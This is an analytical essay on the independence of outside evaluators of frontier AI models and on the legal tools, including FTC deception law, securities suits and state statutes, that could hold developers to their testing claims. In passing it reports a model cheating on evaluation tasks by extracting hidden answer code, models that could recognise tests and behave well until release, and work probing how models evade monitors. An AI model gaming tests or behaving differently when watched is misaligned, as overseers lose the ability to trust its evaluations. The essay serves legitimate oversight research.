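An evaluator can choose its own methods and reach its own conclusions while depending on the developer for almost everything else. When METR (2026) published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it said OpenAI's review had not changed any of its conclusions. It also told readers not to mistake the work for "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information.

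### What the developer controls

The developer chooses who does the testing. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and their staff often know the people whose models they assess. NPR reported that METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. Such ties are hard to avoid because people with the right expertise have usually met. Even without finding a lenient evaluator, a developer can influence the outcome by inviting specialists in a risk that its model handles well.

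Evaluators also need money and computing power. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access and tokens, the units in which developers measure use of a model. METR has acknowledged that these benefits encourage a cordial relationship with the companies. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, so it could probably manage without free tokens, but only their developers can give it access to unreleased models.

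Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, but thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Government testers don't need the developer's money, but they answer to political officials. The Associated Press found that staff at the US centre now report informally to a White House office.

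The developer also decides how long the tests last. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack author miclchen, collects the testing periods that companies and evaluators have made public. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The table gives some of these periods.

| Model | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
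| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research, UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

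Only METR's work on GPT-5 came close to the 20 business days in the AEF-1 standard. METR received the model four weeks before release and spent three of those weeks testing it.

An evaluator that gets too little time can refuse to give a verdict. Anthropic gave Apollo Research a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and declined to provide a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the system card and released the model on 5 February. The refusal protected Apollo's reputation, since Anthropic could not cite a rushed test as reassurance, but it left the public without an assessment from Apollo.

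Depth of access matters as much as time. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that a deceptive model could recognise a test and behave well until its release. Evaluators who see only the model's answers may be unable to tell it from a safe one. Apollo therefore wants white-box access, which lets evaluators examine and alter the model's internals.

METR got more access to GPT-5.6 Sol than an ordinary customer would, including the model's unedited written reasoning and a version that METR calls "railfree", but it still had to rely on OpenAI for some of its evidence. METR tried to estimate the length of software task that Sol could complete half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.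 METR considered neither figure robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

Confidentiality agreements then limit what the evaluator can publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about Sol. METR and OpenAI informally understood that OpenAI would look only for confidential material, and METR says it made no changes that it considered problematic. But such an understanding protects an evaluator only as long as the developer honours it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Even the existence of a relationship may be sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes "lab relationships" among the information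 its staff classify by confidentiality.

Finally, the developer can decline to invite an evaluator back. Apollo Research's list of its own work, *Scheming research*, includes several Claude models from 2025 but no Anthropic model between Opus 4.6 and July 2026. In that period, Apollo assessed three more models for OpenAI and one for Meta. Apollo may have preferred other work, so the gap does not show that Anthropic punished it for refusing to give a verdict, but an outsider would find it hard to detect such a punishment.

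There is also evidence that evaluators don't always lose access when they criticise a developer. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed it. Five months later Anthropic gave METR the deepest access it has announced for any evaluator. However, METR is the best-known group in the field, and a developer would find it more awkward to drop METR than a small newcomer.

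### The auditors of Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how this kind of dependence can affect auditors. The state requires certain polluting factories to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to its regulator. Ordinarily, each factory chose its own auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups and left one under the ordinary system.

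In the other group, they changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool instead of having the plants pay them. Technical staff then visited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The ordinary system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particulates, when the true share was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

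Plants with reformed audits also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The fall was concentrated among the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to penalise.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't establish how much each contributed. It also concerns auditors who falsified a physical measurement, and there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators falsify results. Evaluators who depend on a developer are more likely to accept a narrow question, work with too little time or soften their wording than to falsify results. Back-checks would catch none of these, because a second evaluator who correctly repeated a narrow test would get the same result.

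### What a voluntary regime could copy

Developers could agree by contract to back-checks, in which a second evaluator repeats a random sample of the first evaluator's tests. The developer would keep a copy of the exact model version that the first evaluator tested. Back-checks would cost relatively little and would show whether the results depend on who runs the tests.

Developers could also pool their payments without a law. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading developers. No evaluator would then depend on a single customer. But evaluators would depend on the industry as a whole if the forum also chose which of them received the money, so someone else would have to award the grants.

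Assigning evaluators at random is harder. Developers could agree in advance on a list of qualified evaluators for each risk and accept whoever they drew. But for some risks the list might contain only two or three groups, all wanting to work with the same developers, and a draw among them would do little to make them independent. A developer that drew a strict evaluator could also leave the scheme, whereas the factories in Gujarat were legally required to have an audit. The developers with the most to hide would have the most reason to leave, and only a legal duty to undergo audits, such as the one in Illinois, removes that option.

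Honest reports helped reduce pollution in Gujarat only because they went to a regulator that could close a plant. A voluntary regime could produce equally honest reports on AI models and still leave the developer to decide what to do about them.

### Standards for evaluators

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is an industry group for evaluators, and the signatories set out what they considered the minimum requirements for outside evaluation inside AI companies. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their conflicts of interest, methods, findings and the nature of their access. They say no frontier developer should own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. They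 also want each developer to admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff.

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the same day. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, so the partnership appears to fail the condition on other business. Anthropic has since said that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's fees, but it still has a commercial reason to protect the reputation of Anthropic's products.

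METR would do better on payment, since it takes no fees, but the letter's conditions address free tokens and friendships only through disclosure. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. No single organisation with the necessary expertise is likely to satisfy everyone, which is a reason to have several evaluators with different backers, as the letter recommends.

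Another approach is to grade audits by how much they can prove. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, defines an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At AAL-2, the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers, they see more of the company and rely less on its word. Assurance rises through AAL-3 to AAL-4, where verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

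With these levels, a developer could not describe both four days of testing and a year of inspection as "independently evaluated". Most of the tests in the table above would reach AAL-1 at best. A company that intended to deceive its auditors would be unlikely to agree to terms that prevented it, so a voluntary regime lacks the protection against deception that the higher levels require.

Publishing the terms of access is easier than either reform. METR published its terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, and SecureBio disclosed that it had four days with Astra. Such statements let readers discount an evaluator's conclusions by roughly the right amount, though they don't make the evaluator more independent. On 14 October 2026, METR proposed that developers always allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and disclosure of access limits and any redactions.

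### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the two leading developers promised to go beyond pre-release testing. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies and have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied by promising "employee-like access", and OpenAI said that assessors should have editorial independence. Two people told Reuters that both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately characterise all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

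Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work inside the company. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, as a rule, the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

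Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. The company has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the first need its approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report under those terms. Anthropic says that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work, and that it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards. That is a plausible reason for Anthropic to comment on drafts, but it doesn't explain why the company needs to approve them. Amodei's promise also made no exception for new evaluators.

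On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors, each with a limited task. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce, a research non-profit, has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which develops tools for examining the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor its training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes Goodfire look more like a contractor than an auditor.

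Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms of OpenAI's projects with outside evaluators. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

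The assessors' access also falls short of an employee's. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company presents the assessments as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, which asks for much less than Altman did.

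Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is legally bound to keep its evaluators indefinitely, and both can dispense with their work, as the Associated Press noted. Apollo's engagement with OpenAI ends after four months and Transluce's after six weeks, so OpenAI can drop an unwelcome assessor by not renewing the agreement, without having to explain a dismissal. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks but concedes that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The most important difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

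### How much secrecy do developers need?

Developers have good reasons to restrict outsiders' access. Details of how a model evades its safeguards could help criminals, and details of its training could help rivals. Evaluators often work for several companies, and they still know one company's methods when they work with the next. Anthropic has therefore separated METR's embedded team from other METR researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects.

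Evaluators can also be a weak point in security. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and others later probed its systems. METR disclosed this in August and believes they obtained nothing sensitive. In a separate case described by OpenAI, a mistake in Irregular's test environment gave models access to the public internet during hacking exercises that should have been isolated. These incidents justify strict rules on where evaluators work and what they can copy, but give little reason to restrict what they may conclude.

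Critics argue that OpenAI's restrictions go well beyond security. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve members of the assessors' teams and choose whom they interview. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An employer that selects the interviewees can leave out the employees most likely to help in this way.

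Employees may also hesitate to speak to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to talk. OpenAI disputes this account. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages, but staff could become more cautious either way.

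The rule on attestation is easier to defend than the approved list. An employee's casual remark may be wrong or out of date, and OpenAI can fairly ask to correct it before it appears in a report. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can say so, and readers will at least know that evidence is missing. They get no such notice when the approved list prevents an interview.

A narrow task can produce useful findings if the evaluator has enough time and can publish them, which weakens the critics' claim that limited access is nearly worthless. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. They published the results in October.

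Anthropic's agreement with METR is the best counterexample to the claim that confidentiality requires a veto. Anthropic has secrets and rivals similar to OpenAI's, yet it gave up the power to block conclusions and kept the power to redact specific categories of information. The agreement also supports part of the developers' case, since METR accepted that it would not routinely see model architecture. Neither side has yet had to show publicly what happens when METR thinks a redaction hides a serious risk.

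## Can a developer be punished for a false claim about evaluation?

Regulators and investors can take a developer to court for a false claim about its evaluations, even though no law required it to arrange any. They rely on general laws against misleading customers and shareholders, which apply to claims about outside testing just as they apply to claims about a car's fuel economy. Unlike the newer statutes written for AI developers, these laws penalise only false statements, so a developer that did no testing and made no claims about it has usually not broken them.

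### The test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices in commerce. In a policy letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) said it would find deception where a material representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. A claim is material if it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled.

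The FTC judges the overall impression a company gives, including claims the company only implies. Suppose a developer announces a model as "independently tested" and discloses on page 140 of the system card that the testers had an earlier version. The claim might still be deceptive, because reasonable buyers may read only the announcement. The FTC also considers the audience. A claim that misleads parents might not mislead security specialists, who know how little a four-day test can show.

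Materiality should be easy to establish for claims about evaluation. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve safety are material, and it says that a finding by another government agency may be material too. A developer that misreported the US centre's results would therefore struggle to argue that customers didn't care about them. But the FTC considers evidence against its presumptions, so the developer could offer testimony from customers who never asked for test results.

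Companies that make objective claims also imply that they have grounds for them. If a developer said, without having measured it, that its safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests, the claim would be deceptive even if the figure turned out to be right.

The FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration, known as puffery, and honest opinions whose source and limits buyers understand. But it decided that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was not puffery, because the phrase lent weight to the seller's other exaggerated claims. An opinion can also be deceptive if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it or misrepresents its basis.

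### Privacy Shield

The closest precedent for a voluntary evaluation regime comes from data protection. Between 2016 and 2020, American companies could receive personal data from the European Union by joining Privacy Shield, a scheme run by the Commerce Department, which also houses the US centre. The *EU-U.S. Privacy Shield Framework Principles* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2016) made joining "entirely voluntary" but compliance compulsory for any company that joined.

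To join, a company had to be subject to the powers of the FTC or a similar agency. It also had to publish a privacy policy that matched the scheme's principles, put that policy into practice and declare publicly that it would follow the principles. The department then added the company to a public list, and the company had to renew its certification every year. A member's public declaration was a representation to its customers, so a member that didn't comply was deceiving them under section 5, and the scheme didn't need a new penalty.

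A company could leave whenever it liked, but it remained responsible for the data it had received as a member. It could keep the data if it went on applying the principles and confirmed this every year, or if it protected the data by another approved method. Otherwise it had to return or delete the data. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Annual Questionnaire for Organizations* warned former members that failing to reply within 30 days could lead to enforcement. The department also kept a public record of companies it had removed from the list, and those companies could no longer imply that they took part. The department's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework Principles*, which govern the successor scheme, keep these rules on joining and leaving.

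RagingWire, a data centre company later renamed NTT Global Data Centers Americas, let its certification lapse in January 2018 but kept claiming membership until October. The Commerce Department twice asked it to renew its certification or remove the claim, and it ignored both requests until the FTC contacted it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NTT Data Center Subsidiary Settles with FTC in Privacy Spat*. In November 2019 the FTC charged the company with four counts of deception, one for falsely claiming membership and three for claiming to comply with the rules. The FTC alleged that the company had not always provided an independent way to resolve complaints, had not verified its privacy practices each year, and had not confirmed after leaving that it would protect or delete the data it kept.

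The company denied most of the allegations, then settled. Under the terms in the FTC's *RagingWire Data Centers, Inc.; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020), it may not misrepresent its membership of any privacy or security programme sponsored by a government or a standard-setting body. An outside assessor approved by the FTC must review its compliance every year while it takes part in Privacy Shield. The order generally lasts 20 years. The EU's highest court had struck down Privacy Shield by the time the FTC (2020) made the settlement final in October, but the order remained valid.

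The same reasoning would apply to a developer that stopped taking part in the US centre's testing but kept advertising that it did. But anyone could check a company's claims against Privacy Shield's published rules and membership list, which isn't possible with the US centre's secret agreements. Privacy Shield's principles also set out duties that companies still had after leaving, and none of the public AI pledges includes such duties.

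### What a first offence costs

RagingWire paid no money, which is normal for a first offence. The FTC can hold a hearing before its own administrative judge and order a company to stop, or it can sue in federal court for an injunction (Fair, 2019). In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency can't recover consumers' losses through such a suit. To recover them, it must normally obtain an administrative order first and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Companies usually face fines only for breaking an existing order against them, but these can exceed $50,000 per violation.

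Rohit Chopra, the only commissioner who voted against the RagingWire settlement, wanted the FTC to ask for more. He pointed to DreamHost, a web-hosting company that checked whether its suppliers belonged to Privacy Shield and appeared to be locked into a five-year contract with RagingWire. Chopra thought customers in this position should be free to renegotiate or leave. He also believed that winning the case instead of settling it would have let the FTC fine other companies that knew of the ruling and broke similar promises. The majority correctly replied that the settlement was stricter than the 14 Privacy Shield orders before it, but those orders were mild.

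A similar settlement with an AI developer could still matter, because the FTC could require regular assessments by an evaluator it had approved. The company would then have to undergo testing, at least while the order applied.

### What investors can sue over

Investors can recover money for a first offence. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, they must show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, and that they relied on it and lost money as a result. Suits over a company's claims of good conduct often fail because judges treat general statements about values and compliance as aspirations that no reasonable investor would rely on.

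In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), shareholders sued after HP's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned over breaches of the company's ethics code. They argued that HP had misled them by promoting the code while he was violating it. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal, calling such a code "inherently aspirational" because a company that publishes standards of conduct isn't claiming that everyone who works there meets them.

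In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the health insurer Cigna had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules and expected to keep devoting significant resources to compliance. Regulators then found serious failures in its Medicare business and barred it from enrolling new customers. Another appeals court upheld the dismissal of the shareholders' suit because the statements were too generic to assure anyone that Cigna was complying.

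The court contrasted Cigna with JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar panel maker that had lost an appeal in 2014. JinkoSolar's prospectus described its pollution-control equipment and the teams that monitored its plants around the clock, but didn't disclose that it was failing to prevent serious pollution at the time. That description was specific enough to mislead investors. On this reasoning, a developer can probably call itself "committed to rigorous evaluation" whatever it does in practice. It would be much more exposed to liability if it told investors that a named evaluator had a month with each model when the evaluator had four days. Safety frameworks fall somewhere in between, because they set standards, as HP's code did, but many also describe procedures that the company says it already follows.

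A public share offering makes false statements riskier for a company. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue the company over a material false statement in its registration documents without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Federal law protects some forecasts by listed companies, but not those made in an initial public offering. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October 2026 and was aiming to list in November, in an offering that could raise $100 billion or more, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. OpenAI was also preparing to list. If a company raised $100 billion with documents that misdescribed its outside testing, and its shares fell by 5% when the truth came out, the buyers could claim about $5 billion.

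### State consumer law and Kasky v. Nike

States also have consumer protection laws, many of them modelled on section 5. A well-known California case concerned a company's statements about its own conduct. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike's suppliers in Asia of mistreating workers. Nike defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. It also promoted a favourable report it had commissioned from Andrew Young, a former US ambassador who had visited 12 factories. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike in 1998, alleging that its statements were false and misleading.

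Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, in which the constitution protects even some false statements. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to three. It held that Nike's statements were commercial speech because they were factual claims by a company about its own business, aimed at potential customers to promote sales. The constitution doesn't protect commercial speech that is false or misleading. The US Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it without a ruling. Nike settled in 2003 by paying $1.5 million to a factory-monitoring organisation, so no court decided whether its statements were false.

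A developer's blog post about its outside testers would fit the California court's description of commercial speech quite well, even if the company also meant it as a contribution to the debate on AI policy. But Californians voted in 2004 to limit private suits to people who had lost money or property, so Kasky, who claimed no loss of his own, could not bring his case today. A business that bought access to a model because of a false claim about testing could probably sue.

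State attorneys general can sue without showing a loss of their own. On 14 October 2026, eight of them separately sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users about ChatGPT's safety. They want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until there are more safeguards. That would go far beyond correcting a false statement, and a court may be reluctant to order it in a consumer case. OpenAI has defended its protections for young users, and the allegations are unproven.

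The suits are mainly about how the chatbot treats its users, but they may help show how much courts will excuse as puffery. Idaho alleges that OpenAI misled the public into believing that ChatGPT was a "safe, teen-appropriate tool that puts safety first" (quoted in Common Dreams, *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*). The claim to put safety first is vague by itself, so Idaho has a better chance with the claim that ChatGPT is appropriate for teenagers, which the state can compare with what the chatbot told them.

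### Three sample sentences

The table applies these tests to three sentences that a developer might publish.

| Sentence | What would make it false or misleading | Could it support a case? |
|---|---|---|
| "An outside body tested this model before release" | Nobody tested it, or the testers had a significantly different version | Yes, under consumer and securities law |
| "We will test every model" | The company never meant to, or released an untested model while the promise stood | Sometimes; the FTC has an easier task than investors |
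| "We take safety seriously" | Little that anyone could prove | Rarely, unless it reinforces a specific false claim |

The first sentence makes a claim about the past that the evaluator's records can confirm or refute. The claim is harder to challenge if it is technically true. A single afternoon of testing would make it literally true, although many buyers would take "tested" to mean something more thorough. The FTC might then need a survey or expert evidence to show what buyers understood, and the developer would point out that no binding standard defines an adequate test.

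A developer that breaks the promise in the second sentence hasn't necessarily lied, because it may have meant to keep it. Investors would normally need evidence that the developer never intended to keep it, such as an email showing that it planned to release the next model untested. The FTC can rely more on what the developer did afterwards, because it has found failure to perform promised services to be a deceptive practice.

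The developer might argue that "every model" meant only frontier models, as OpenAI did when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1. This defence is weaker against the FTC than under the public pledges. If reasonable consumers could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the FTC holds the seller responsible for the false one.

Statements like "We take safety seriously" failed to support claims against HP and Cigna. A company could be careless for years and still sincerely believe such a statement. The statement becomes more useful to a plaintiff if the company also claims to have run a test that never took place.

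### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The agency had begun the inquiry that summer, as reports emerged of AI models breaking into outside systems during tests. The headline of *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) also includes METR, an evaluator that OpenAI and Anthropic had both used to analyse incidents involving their models.

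The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, on 14 October. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The marketing materials are especially relevant to deception because investigators can compare what a company told its customers with its own records.

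On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its share-offering documents, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. In the documents, Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, thought that the administration's focus on Anthropic appeared to support this prediction. The evidence that the scrutiny is disproportionate is thin, because the FTC said that people at other AI companies, which it did not name, had received similar demands.

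By 4 November the FTC had not announced any formal action against either company or a date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had said in September that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots cause. He also said that logs showed the systems had followed instructions and had not acted on their own. His remarks may point to an unfairness case, which can cover injuries that consumers could not reasonably avoid, even if the company told no lies.

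The inquiry matters for voluntary evaluation even if the FTC never brings a case. Developers and evaluators can keep their agreements from the public, but a confidentiality clause generally doesn't block a subpoena. The FTC could compare an evaluator's draft with the developer's comments and the published system card. According to Curi's source, the FTC plans to send demands to other AI organisations later. But answering 50 pages of questions is expensive for a non-profit, and some small evaluators may decide that testing a developer's models isn't worth the legal risk.

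### Silence, withdrawal and the choice to prosecute

A developer that says nothing about its evaluations is fairly safe from a deception claim. The FTC accepts that some omissions are lawful even if consumers would benefit from the information. An omission is deceptive if it makes the company's other statements misleading, or if it fails to correct a false belief that buyers reasonably formed from the company's conduct. For example, offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, so a developer can't stay silent about a fault that makes a model unfit for ordinary use. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court similarly held that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5 over pure silence.

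Suppose outside experts easily defeat a model's biological safeguards. If the developer publishes nothing about biological risk, neither the FTC nor investors would have much of a case. If it announces that experts tested the safeguards but omits the result, it has told a half-truth, and both could sue. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the developer to publish less. Nike similarly withheld its next corporate responsibility report after the California ruling.

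A developer can also end a promise by publicly withdrawing it. After Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training in February 2026, nobody could reasonably claim that the old pledge misled them about its later conduct. But a company can't withdraw a promise retroactively. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The company had collected customers' data under a promise not to share it, then rented the data out and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. Gateway still had to keep the old promise for the data it had already collected. A developer that withdraws a promise to test future models has usually received nothing comparable from its customers, so the old promise has less to protect.

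Even a clear falsehood goes unpunished under section 5 if the FTC decides not to act, because customers can't sue under it. The RagingWire case took about 20 months from the FTC's first contact to the proposed settlement, and a developer might release several models in that time. Ferguson, who leads the inquiry into developers, also helps run the administration's AI policy as co-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the president's AI task force.

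State attorneys general can act when the FTC doesn't. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. But most attorneys general are elected, and their voters probably care more about what ChatGPT says to children than about an error in a system card.

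## Which laws turn voluntary promises into duties?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each developer still decides what its framework promises, but promises it could once break without legal penalty become duties for as long as they stay in the framework. The European Union imposes its own duties and offers a voluntary code as one way to meet them. Unlike the laws against deception, these laws apply even to developers that would prefer to make no public statements.

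### Enforcing a company's own rules

In 1982 the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a way to make companies' own rules legally binding, which he called enforced self-regulation. Each company would use its knowledge of its work to write the rules, a regulator would approve them or send them back, and the state would punish violations of the approved rules as offences.

The American AI laws don't require an official to approve a developer's framework before it takes effect, so the state enforces whatever the developer chose to write. Suppose a framework promises outside testers 20 business days with every new model, and the developer gives them four. Under these laws, the state can sue the developer for a penalty, whereas otherwise the developer would just lose some trust if anybody found out. But if the framework promises only to "work with external experts where appropriate", the developer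 can give testers four days, or no time at all, without breaking its promise.

### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in the AGORA archive of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a frontier model and avoid those duties.

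A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escape control. The framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities and how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

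One of the ten topics is the developer's approach to using third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The developer doesn't have to use any, but when it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Google took five months to explain the British government's part in testing Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a developer that releases a frontier model in 2026 must report the extent of outside involvement by the day of release, even if there was none. The law doesn't say how detailed this account must be, so a developer could probably leave out the evaluators' names, the length of their access and the version they tested.

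Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. It is unclear whether the US centre's testing agreements are contracts. If they are, and if they forbid a company from mentioning a test, the company might lawfully leave that test out of its report.

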